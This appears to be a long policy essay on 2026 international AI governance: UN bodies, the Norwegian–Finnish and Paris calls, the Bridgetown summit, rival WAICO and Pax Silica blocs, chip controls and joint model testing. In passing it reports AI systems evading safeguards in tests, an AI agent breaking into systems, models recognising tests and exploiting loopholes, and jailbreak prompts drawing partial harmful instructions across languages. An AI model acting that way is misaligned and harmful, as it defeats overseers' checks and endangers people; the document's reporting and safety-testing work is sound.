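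The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July, described rapid progress in reasoning, coding and science, and risks ranging from discrimination to superintelligence that people might struggle to control. The panel has also warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). Its first brief, in September, dealt with the loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Such reports could make it easier for governments to agree that they face the same danger, which is one of the conditions for restraint. But the panel has no power to test models or demand companies' records, and Guterres had to invite the leading laboratories to engage with it.

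The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called it the first meeting of all UN members devoted to governing AI. Governments discussed one theme at a time, in up to two parallel sessions, each co-chaired by a government and an outside organisation. According to the United Nations, members of the scientific panel or other experts could introduce the subject before a panel discussion, and then governments and others who had signed up to speak gave their views. The Dialogue's co-chairs, ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, put the main ideas into a non-binding summary. A second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, according to UN India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

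Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reported Guterres as saying that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never before taken part in any discussion of AI. This can't be literally true, because it would leave at most 82 of the UN's 193 members with earlier experience, and 86 countries had backed the New Delhi declaration five months before. He probably meant the smaller groups in which governments draft principles and standards. That would roughly match the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025), which counted 118 countries outside every significant AI governance initiative. Even on this reading, the Dialogue gave most countries their first regular seat in talks on AI governance.

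Taking part in the meetings doesn't guarantee influence. According to the Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights and technology, participants at an event held alongside the Dialogue concluded that international bodies had created places to exchange views but had not shown how those views affected the outcome. NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* proposed that governments, regulators and the scientific panel use the meetings to write a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories and rules on what developers must disclose. Guterres asked for something very similar in November.

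The UN is also building a network to help countries acquire AI skills and equipment. By July, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for it, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). China usually prefers to discuss AI in the UN, where developing countries have most of the votes. It has also started its own organisation, WAICO, partly for those countries.

### The Norwegian–Finnish call

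On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a more ambitious text at UN headquarters. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) opens with recent cases of AI systems evading safeguards during tests and breaking into real systems. It has three demands:

- Companies should test models before release and give qualified outsiders enough access to judge the risks.
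- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also help countries in every region get access to expertise and trusted evaluations.
- UN members should explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed at the launch. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the UAE. By late November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that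 the United States, China, Britain and France were missing at the launch.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). By signing, the UAE therefore backed something close to Al Olama's uranium proposal of 2023. However, IAEA inspectors mainly check that countries without nuclear weapons do not build them, while the United States, China and the other recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. If an AI institution copied this arrangement, it could inspect Norway and Kenya thoroughly but leave out the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

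The signatories also did not define the thresholds, more than two years after ministers in Seoul had agreed to identify them. Suppose governments chose as a threshold the ability to break into a well-defended bank without human help. A company in California finds that its unreleased model can do this, and independent evaluators confirm it. The American government informs the institution, which convenes a meeting. The call does not specify whether the company may release the model before the meeting, or what happens if governments disagree there. The United States has not signed the call, so it has not promised to inform the institution in the first place.

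### The Paris Call

Macron, by contrast, brought in the companies. His effort grew out of the summit of the G7 group of rich democracies at Évian in June 2026, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing", according to WOKV. On 9 November about 50 government leaders, executives, researchers and others met in Paris or joined by video. The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

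ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), citing a statement from the French presidency, reports that governments, developers and researchers committed to building a common framework for assessing advanced models. The framework will cover cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers, and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also promised to improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents.

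Developers agreed to disclose the known capabilities, limits and risks of their models, help qualified independent experts evaluate them, and have a way to shut the models down. Governments agreed to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The first signatories included the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). All except France had already joined the Norwegian–Finnish call. Ten companies signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. So did four non-profits: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can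 it do?* also includes Japan among the early supporters.

Later counts differ slightly. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, cited 17 states and 10 AI developers. At the summit, Macron cited 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, dpa-AFX reported. Another government and another company may have joined in between. Macron may also have counted people while Gill counted countries and firms, since Finland's president and prime minister had both signed the September call.

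The company signatures are the most useful part because Anthropic and OpenAI build some of the most capable models in the world. Both have promised things their own government has not asked of them in any treaty. Companies had also made promises in Seoul, but a public repository would let outsiders see who had kept them, since missing or incomplete entries would be obvious.

The list of signatories still has large gaps. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed at the launch, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and no Chinese developer was on the list. The US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting, so the US government was at least willing to listen. China may be harder to bring in. Macron had said at Évian that democracies want to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian regimes, and a Chinese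 official could reasonably conclude that China was not welcome, even though Bahrain, which is hardly a democracy, was included.

The French presidency did not announce a timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow up on it.

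The next serious incident will be a better test of the call than its wording. OpenAI has now promised to help improve early warnings, but the promise will have changed very little if a government again has to wait months to hear that one of the company's agents has broken in, as Australia did after the Medicare breach.

### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. The two hosts issued the closing declaration, and governments did not negotiate a text. Berliner Zeitung described the declaration as a political appeal without firm financial commitments. Military AI was not on the agenda, but Guterres used the summit to repeat his call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

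His main request was for a multilateral AI risk management framework. It would contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot yet apply these measures. In his speech he asked governments to develop the framework within a year. Speaking to reporters afterwards, he asked governments only to "begin discussions" on it.

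Governments would remain free to regulate as they like. Gill had explained beforehand that the framework is meant to help countries build their own safety systems, and is neither a treaty nor a regulation. WAM (2026) reported that Guterres wanted comparable assessments, common terms and shared lessons from serious incidents, but not one model for everybody. A regulator in Nairobi could then read a test result from Seoul and know what the testers had measured, without either country changing its laws.

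Many countries could do little with such a result today. According to Gill, high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to digital incidents and low-income countries have six. Guterres therefore proposed a Global Fund for AI, with initial pledges of about $3 billion. He had named the same sum in New Delhi in February, calling it less than 1 percent of one technology company's annual revenue, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*. Nine months later the Bridgetown declaration still listed no donors. Split equally, the money would give $27 million to each of the 111 countries he described as new to the subject. This could pay for a small testing team for several years but would not buy much computing power.

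Mottley had more specific demands. When asked, she agreed that a laboratory should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to cut off the model in an emergency. She wanted the power to switch a model off to be a condition of buying it. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a supplier could decline to sell there. Declining would be much harder if many governments insisted on the same condition.

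The UN expected the United States to send a senior diplomat and China to send experts, according to HeadTopics' preview of the summit. This was low-level representation for the two countries that Guterres accused of holding most of the world's capacity to turn AI into weapons. After the summit, Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either country had promised anything. Guterres may not be able to do much about it, because he leaves office at the end of December. He promised to recommend the subject to his successor, whom UN members had not yet chosen, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*.

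### Breadth and depth

Wide membership has practical uses. If dozens of governments agreed on a definition of an AI incident and a reporting form, the United States and China could use both in their own channel, and neither would have to accept the other's draft. A UN definition would also reach countries with rented servers that an escaped AI agent might pass through.

Including more countries can also help find faults that the developers miss. In an issue brief for Bridgetown, the UN's scientific panel stressed testing models in local languages. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* reports that panel member Vukosi Marivate said models perform worse and may be less safe in many of these languages, including African and Caribbean creole languages. A safeguard that works in English but fails in a creole language is a weakness for everyone, because anyone can type in that language.

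A rule is also more legitimate when more states take part in making it. An AI agent that breaks into a bank in Barbados harms people who had no part in the decision to build it, and a rule made by two governments would give them no say. A group of 32 states can speak for more of the people at risk, but it can't do much to reduce the risk at its source. If every signatory of the Norwegian–Finnish call stopped developing AI, the American companies at the frontier would continue.

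No text from the summits or the UN binds the countries where companies build AI models. The signatories have given up very little, and no one has the authority to check whether they keep their commitments. China's better record of signing is weak evidence of restraint, because it has mostly signed texts that require nothing difficult of Chinese companies.

RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* argued in 2025 for a narrower approach that concentrates on security risks, with other states helping to build consensus between the major powers. That seems right for limits on AI, which would need the United States and China to agree first and could then spread to other countries. Definitions and reporting rules work better with many countries involved from the start, since they become more useful with each country that adopts them.

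Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before selling in a market. If a market as large as the European Union required this, Google and Meta would have a commercial reason to allow independent tests, whatever the US government thought of the call. This would be much stronger than another declaration, but it would also confirm some of the Trump administration's suspicions.

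### The American objection and the reply

The day after Støre and Stubb launched their call, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). His administration prefers voluntary promises at home. Also in September, a group of American technology executives agreed with him on a voluntary code of conduct.

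There is a serious argument against global AI rules. American companies build the leading models, so the rules would restrict them most, while most of the governments writing the rules would lose little if the models came later or performed worse. A slow international process could also produce standards for dangers that were out of date by the time everyone agreed. And if China signed the rules and ignored them, only the United States would have slowed down.

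These are good reasons to be wary of a global licensing body, but much weaker reasons to refuse shared tests or incident reports. Two countries can use the same test for dangerous biological knowledge and respond differently to the result. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but insisted that countries could oversee models in different ways. The Trump administration already wants exchanges on both testing and incidents in its talks with China.

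Nuclear power offers a precedent. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union told nobody abroad, and Swedish technicians noticed the radiation two days later. By September governments had agreed on a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. It requires a country to notify others of an accident that could affect them, and to tell them when and where it happened and what they need to know to protect themselves. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all joined. The convention created no world regulator, and each country continued to license its own reactors.

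Washington could still reply that shared tests rarely stay voluntary. Once a common test exists, a government can refuse to buy a model that fails it, and an insurer or a court may treat it as the minimum expected of a careful company. Macron's proposal on market access would openly make such tests compulsory. But American companies that sell abroad already have to satisfy foreign governments, and 30 different national tests would be more trouble for them than one. The United States would also have more influence over a common test if it helped write it.

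It is harder to argue that the Norwegian–Finnish call is harmless to American independence, because an institution that can "enable verification" might one day ask to inspect a data centre in Texas. The call's supporters could begin with the incident reports and common tests, which the United States has no strong reason to oppose, and postpone the institution until Washington and Beijing have agreed to a limit that needs checking.

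## The American and Chinese groupings and the contest over chips

While the UN was trying to bring every country into one discussion, the United States and China each set up its own grouping. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI and chips among countries it trusts. China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026, mainly for developing countries. Neither grouping limits the AI its members may build.

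| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Founding text | Treaty | Non-binding declaration |
| Size | 38 founding members | 25 signatories |
| Notable members | China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Vietnam, Iran | United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, the EU, the Netherlands, Israel, India, the UAE |
| Notable absentees | United States, the EU and its members, Japan, India, the UAE | China, Russia, Brazil, Canada, Mexico |
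| In both | Kazakhstan | Kazakhstan |

### WAICO's founding agreement

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more signed two weeks later. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37, most of them in Asia, Africa and Latin America. A 38th had joined by November.

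Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. The agreement aims to make AI available to everyone, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, deal with risks together, and create an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for developing the technology. The last aim is probably directed at American export controls. The agreement covers only civilian AI, which leaves out the military uses that rival governments fear most.

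Most of WAICO's planned work is practical. It will train people, help members align their technical standards, encourage open-source AI, and match countries that need AI services with suppliers. A health ministry in Zambia, for instance, could ask for software to read X-rays and receive offers from companies in other member states. Many of those companies would be Chinese, so WAICO could also boost Chinese exports. Xi has also offered training places to developing countries, and at the launch he called WAICO an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

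A Council takes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council tries to reach consensus first. If it fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting are enough, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 have to attend, and 18 of them can carry a decision if nobody abstains. That is fewer than half the membership. (Magliveras puts the minimum for the original 29 signatories at 13 votes, but under these rules it is 14.)

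The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. China approved it first, in November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). If WAICO began work with three members, two could hold a meeting, and if one of them abstained, the other could decide a question alone. Magliveras worries that WAICO would then be little more than a bilateral arrangement. The risk will shrink as more countries ratify, and a member that dislikes the result can leave with a year's notice.

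Members will pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency, with some allowance for what poorer countries can afford. WAICO may also take money from other governments, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from its projects. The Council must approve donations, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. China proposed WAICO, hosts it and is its richest member, so it could easily end up supplying much of the money and gaining considerable informal influence.

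European governments have another reason to stay away. Ludovika, published by a Hungarian university, notes that none of the statements on WAICO discussed human rights, except perhaps through a reference to the safe use of AI. But any state may apply to join, and the Council can admit non-members as observers, so the United States could in principle attend without joining.

### Pax Silica and what its members promise

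Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI. The European Commission signed the declaration for the EU in June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

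Pax Silica's members want to depend less on suppliers that might cut them off, and to expand production in countries they trust, across minerals, energy, chips, advanced manufacturing and data centres. They also want to build trusted information networks, including fibre-optic cables (Ng, 2025, *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*). Singapore's digital ministry describes the declaration as non-binding (MDDI, 2025).

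Pax Silica's membership makes more sense in light of how chips are made. American companies design most of the leading AI chips. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, Japan supplies many of the materials, South Korea makes much of the memory, and Taiwan manufactures the most advanced processors. All of them take part in Pax Silica if one counts Taiwan, as Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* does. The group's weak point is minerals, because China refines around 90 percent of the world's rare earths. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative* lists Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan among the newer signatories, and all three have minerals that the others need.

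The UAE was the ninth country to sign the Pax Silica declaration, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE signs Pax Silica declaration to advance AI-era security*. It brings energy, money and data centres, and signing fits its wider alignment with Washington. It does not belong to WAICO, despite Al Olama's view that excluding any party from a global conversation is harmful.

On 15 November 2026 ten members, including the UAE and India, signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. In it, the members say they want to protect technologies that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, as well as the ports, networks and power systems that AI supply chains rely on. The declaration reaffirms that members should cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology.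 It also provides for working groups on innovation policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure supply-chain hubs, and the security of AI systems. The text uses Trump's term "super intelligence", and a footnote explains that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

Bean reports that critics find Pax Silica unfocused and centred on the United States, and its choice of members odd, since Canada and Mexico are missing. The declaration isn't binding, so it doesn't require members to refuse Chinese customers. The pressure to do so comes from American export controls, which bind anyone who wants American chips.

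### Kazakhstan signs both

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026 and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that the country needs technology from both superpowers and wants a say in the rules. Its minerals and its trade route across the Caspian Sea give it more to bargain with than most countries without frontier AI have.

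In August Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that signed the statement on access to AI. The letter warned that taking part in Pax Silica could be incompatible with joining rival initiatives, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). It urged countries to "choose deliberately" and said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", as quoted in IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances*.

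The department had reportedly not sent the letter and could still change it. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan objected to the idea, according to IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). Uzbekistan would face the same choice because it belongs to WAICO and wants closer ties with the United States. In October, RUSI still counted Kazakhstan as a member of both groups. Washington may have been testing the reaction, or it may have decided that getting Kazakhstan's minerals matters more than securing its loyalty.

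### Chips and rented computing power

In October 2022, the United States began requiring licences to sell China its most advanced AI chips and many of the tools for making them. The rule defined the chips by their performance, so Nvidia, the leading American designer, made versions for China that fell just below the limits. Washington restricted those a year later. Nvidia then designed another, the H20, and in April 2025 the government required a licence for that too.

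That summer Trump changed course and let Nvidia resume H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025, in the same week that Pax Silica began, he said that Nvidia could sell a much more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that such chips are dangerous in Chinese hands, because a fee does not make them safer.

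Chinese companies could also use chips they couldn't import by renting computing power abroad. A laboratory in Beijing could send its data and code over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there, and download the result. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

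The owner of a data centre in Malaysia, a WAICO member, may have to choose between a large Chinese customer and a reliable supply of American chips, even though the Malaysian government can stay neutral.

The American security case is that the most capable models can help an army or an intelligence service attack a rival's networks, and that developers need enormous numbers of chips to train such models and run them at scale. The United States and its partners control most of the supply. If Chinese companies have fewer chips, the argument goes, China's armed forces will get weaker systems and get them later. Washington also assumes, reasonably, that Chinese companies could not refuse if the state asked for their models. But the same chips run translation services and hospital software, so a rule broad enough to slow the army would also slow much of the economy.

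Chinese officials reject this reasoning and say that Washington stretches the idea of national security to hold back a competitor. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls of its own, requiring licences for rare earths, which go into magnets, weapons and chip-making equipment, and even for some foreign products that contain small amounts of them. It suspended most of the new rules within weeks as part of a trade truce. Washington saw the episode as a good argument for Pax Silica, while Beijing took it as proof that China could put pressure on the United States too.

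### Copied models and lost access

American developers accuse Chinese companies of getting around the shortage of chips by copying their models through distillation. A developer using this technique sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which costs far less than discovering everything from scratch. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, about as many as a heavy user might have, which helps to explain why copying is difficult to spot.

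Distillation is a common and legitimate technique when a company applies it to its own models. The dispute is about consent, since American companies forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build a competitor. Critics reply that these companies trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't address the safety concern that a copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards.

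ChinaTalk estimates that China gains about seven months from American work, but only part of that comes from distillation. The estimate also includes gains from published research and from imitating methods that have already worked.

In June 2026, foreign nationals, including those from allied countries, briefly lost access to two of Anthropic's models. Japanese and Emirati customers had reason to notice, especially as governments met in Washington that month for the second Pax Silica summit. Al Bannai's warning about being "hostage" to a foreign supplier also applies to members of the American grouping. Some of them may now spend more on their own models, or keep a Chinese model in reserve because nobody abroad can switch off a model whose weights are already on their servers.

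Efforts to stop the copying of models may also make safety work harder. Researchers looking for a model's weaknesses send it thousands of unusual questions, often through several accounts. A company trying to detect distillation could easily mistake them for people copying its model, particularly if they work in China.

### How the groupings could deepen the race

Critics of such groupings fear that cooperation within each one gives its members more resources for a race with the other. Pax Silica, the American grouping, is the better evidence for this. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes its aim as building a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China, and NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reports that countries are treating computing power, silicon, minerals and energy as shared strategic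 assets for the first time. If the plan works, American developers will have more chips and energy and fewer shortages, which Chinese planners would have strong reason to take into account.

WAICO pools much less. SESEC notes that most of WAICO's members have limited technology, so they cannot add much to China's frontier models. They offer customers, votes in international bodies and a wider market for Chinese standards. These could matter a great deal in ten years, but they will not help Chinese laboratories train better models in the short term.

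Pax Silica could also weaken an existing restraint. The United States and China can currently hurt each other without using force, by withholding chips and minerals respectively. In 2025, China's threat to withhold minerals helped bring about a truce. Reducing the members' dependence on Chinese minerals is a sensible precaution, but it would remove one of the few peaceful ways China could punish the United States for breaking an agreement on AI. This is a typical security dilemma, though it will develop slowly because new mines and refineries take years to build.

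The evidence that neutral states have to choose a side is mixed. The UAE gave up Chinese partners for American chips, but Kazakhstan has so far avoided choosing, and no government has published an ultimatum. The chip rules exert more pressure than the groupings do, since they would push data-centre owners to choose even if neither grouping existed.

### What would make them useful later

The more hopeful view is that groupings develop habits and standards that outsiders can adopt later. Chip controls themselves have a precedent. From 1949 the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to keep sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. They dissolved it in 1994, and two years later many of the same countries founded the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and sensitive goods, which kept some of the old control lists and had Russia as a member. But Russia joined after the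 Cold War had ended, so the case gives little evidence of how a grouping can ease a rivalry, though it shows how one can outlast it.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a more encouraging precedent. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on rules for selling nuclear equipment to other countries because both wanted fewer nuclear states, even though they were aiming thousands of warheads at each other. The closest equivalent in AI would be an agreement to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, a goal Bessent presented as a reason for the talks with China. Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO was set up for this, although the working group on AI security in San Francisco could discuss it.

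Countries from both rival groups have signed the same safety text, the Norwegian–Finnish call. Its first signatories included Kenya and South Africa from WAICO; Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UAE from Pax Silica; and Kazakhstan, which belongs to both. This is probably the best evidence that the division is still shallow. The division would deepen if the two groups adopted incompatible technical standards, because a company that had built its systems around one set would resist switching to the other. The groups could avoid much of this problem by using the same definition of an AI incident and the same tests, whatever they do about chips.

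Supporters of export controls make the separate argument that denying China chips slows it enough for American developers to be careful. There is decent evidence that it slows China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But the gap between Chinese and American models is still close to its average since 2023, so four years of controls have not visibly widened it. China might well have caught up without the controls, but they have also given it a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would make future controls less effective.

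The second half of the argument has little support. A longer lead would allow time for caution, but the American government has not said how it would use that time. Qian could not find anyone in Washington who would name a lead large enough to justify slowing down. Controls may even be self-defeating if officials see each extra month of lead as a success to build on.

Chip controls may also make the United States more willing to hold back and China less willing. In the stag hunt, a state that scores 0 when it restrains itself alone has to be two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same. If controls raise that score to 1 for the United States, because China would need longer to take advantage of an American pause, the United States needs to be only 50 percent sure that China will restrain itself. If they lower the score to −1 for China, because it would have fewer chips to catch up with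 after pausing alone, China needs to be 75 percent sure of the United States. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the effects is plausible. Mutual restraint needs both countries, so controls make it more likely only if American fear is the main obstacle and Washington can do something to reassure Beijing.

Washington could attach a condition to its chip controls. It might, for example, promise to license a set number of chips for Chinese companies that accept the same safety tests and outside audits as American ones, and to withdraw the licences if they cheat. This would give China a reason to show restraint and keep its word. The UAE has already accepted audits in return for chips. China is much prouder and more suspicious, and would be unlikely to admit American auditors unless Chinese ones could visit data centres in the United States.

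## Scientists and testing institutes working across borders

American and Chinese scientists began discussing their concerns about AI before their governments agreed to talk. These discussions don't require audits or chip licences. Most cross-border work on AI safety takes one of four forms.

| | Who takes part | What it produces | American and Chinese role |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, with advisers whom governments nominate | A regular review of the evidence | China backs the 2026 edition, the United States backed only the first |
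| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior scientists, in a personal capacity | Joint statements | Scientists from both |
| Singapore Consensus | Researchers from universities, companies and institutes | A list of research priorities | Researchers from both |
| Network of government AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Joint tests and guidance on testing | The United States is a member, China is not |

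### A report that makes no recommendations

At Bletchley Park in 2023, governments asked for a shared account of what advanced AI can do and how it might go wrong. Britain commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the work. The first full International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for producing the report. Each country that attended the Bletchley summit nominates one member of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. The chair chooses the writers and makes the final decisions on the text. Panel members who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The report must stay neutral on policy and may not make recommendations.

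Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line, so each has a chance to weaken a finding. Bengio can publish a finding that the US or Chinese government dislikes, but neither has to accept it.

The panel's nominees come from different professions. China nominated Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, while the United States nominated a lawyer from its Commerce Department, according to the July 2025 panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*.

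Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list 29 countries with nominees for the 2026 edition, including China and the UAE but not the United States. Bengio has confirmed that the American government commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether it objected to the content or was withdrawing from international agreements in general. The industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the UAE's G42, but no Chinese company.

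The second edition is narrower than the first, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on dangers from the most advanced AI. As Brookings notes, it therefore overlaps less with the UN's scientific panel, which Bengio also co-chairs. It also finds that tests before release have become less reliable, because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. This is a problem for anyone who wants countries to test models together.

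### Red lines and research priorities

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are Track II diplomacy, which means unofficial talks between people who don't represent their governments. Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley started them in 2023 with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The group has met at Ditchley Park in England and in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

The scientists called for coordinated global action at Ditchley and agreed on "red lines" for AI in Beijing in March 2024, as Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) recount in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. Under these red lines, AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers or regulators.

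These lines are much more specific than anything the two governments have signed, but they still leave a lot to judgement. The one on cyberattacks covers attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, and the Medicare breach probably did too little damage to count.

The Singapore Consensus sorts research priorities into three groups: measuring the risks of a system, building systems that do what people intend, and keeping control of a system once it is running. It came out of a meeting in Singapore in April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Nobody promised money or divided up the work. The list is useful mainly as evidence that specialists in the United States and China see the same technical problems. Their governments could cite it if they wanted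 to fund joint projects.

### What the institutes' joint tests found

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, and in 2024 ten of them formed a network. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network dropped the word "safety" from its name and Britain became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

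The network has published three joint tests. The first, in November 2024, was a pilot that used testing software from Britain and Singapore on one of Meta's open models.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) examined whether safeguards work outside English. The testing institutes translated 699 English prompts into up to nine other languages. The prompts covered crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Singapore ran them through two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another model graded the answers, and then people who knew the language checked the grades.

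Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. They worked best against requests to violate intellectual property and worst against attempts to trick the model. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, a model sometimes warned the user and then gave some of the harmful instructions. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, models tended not to refuse bluntly, which can make it harder for a grader to tell whether they refused.

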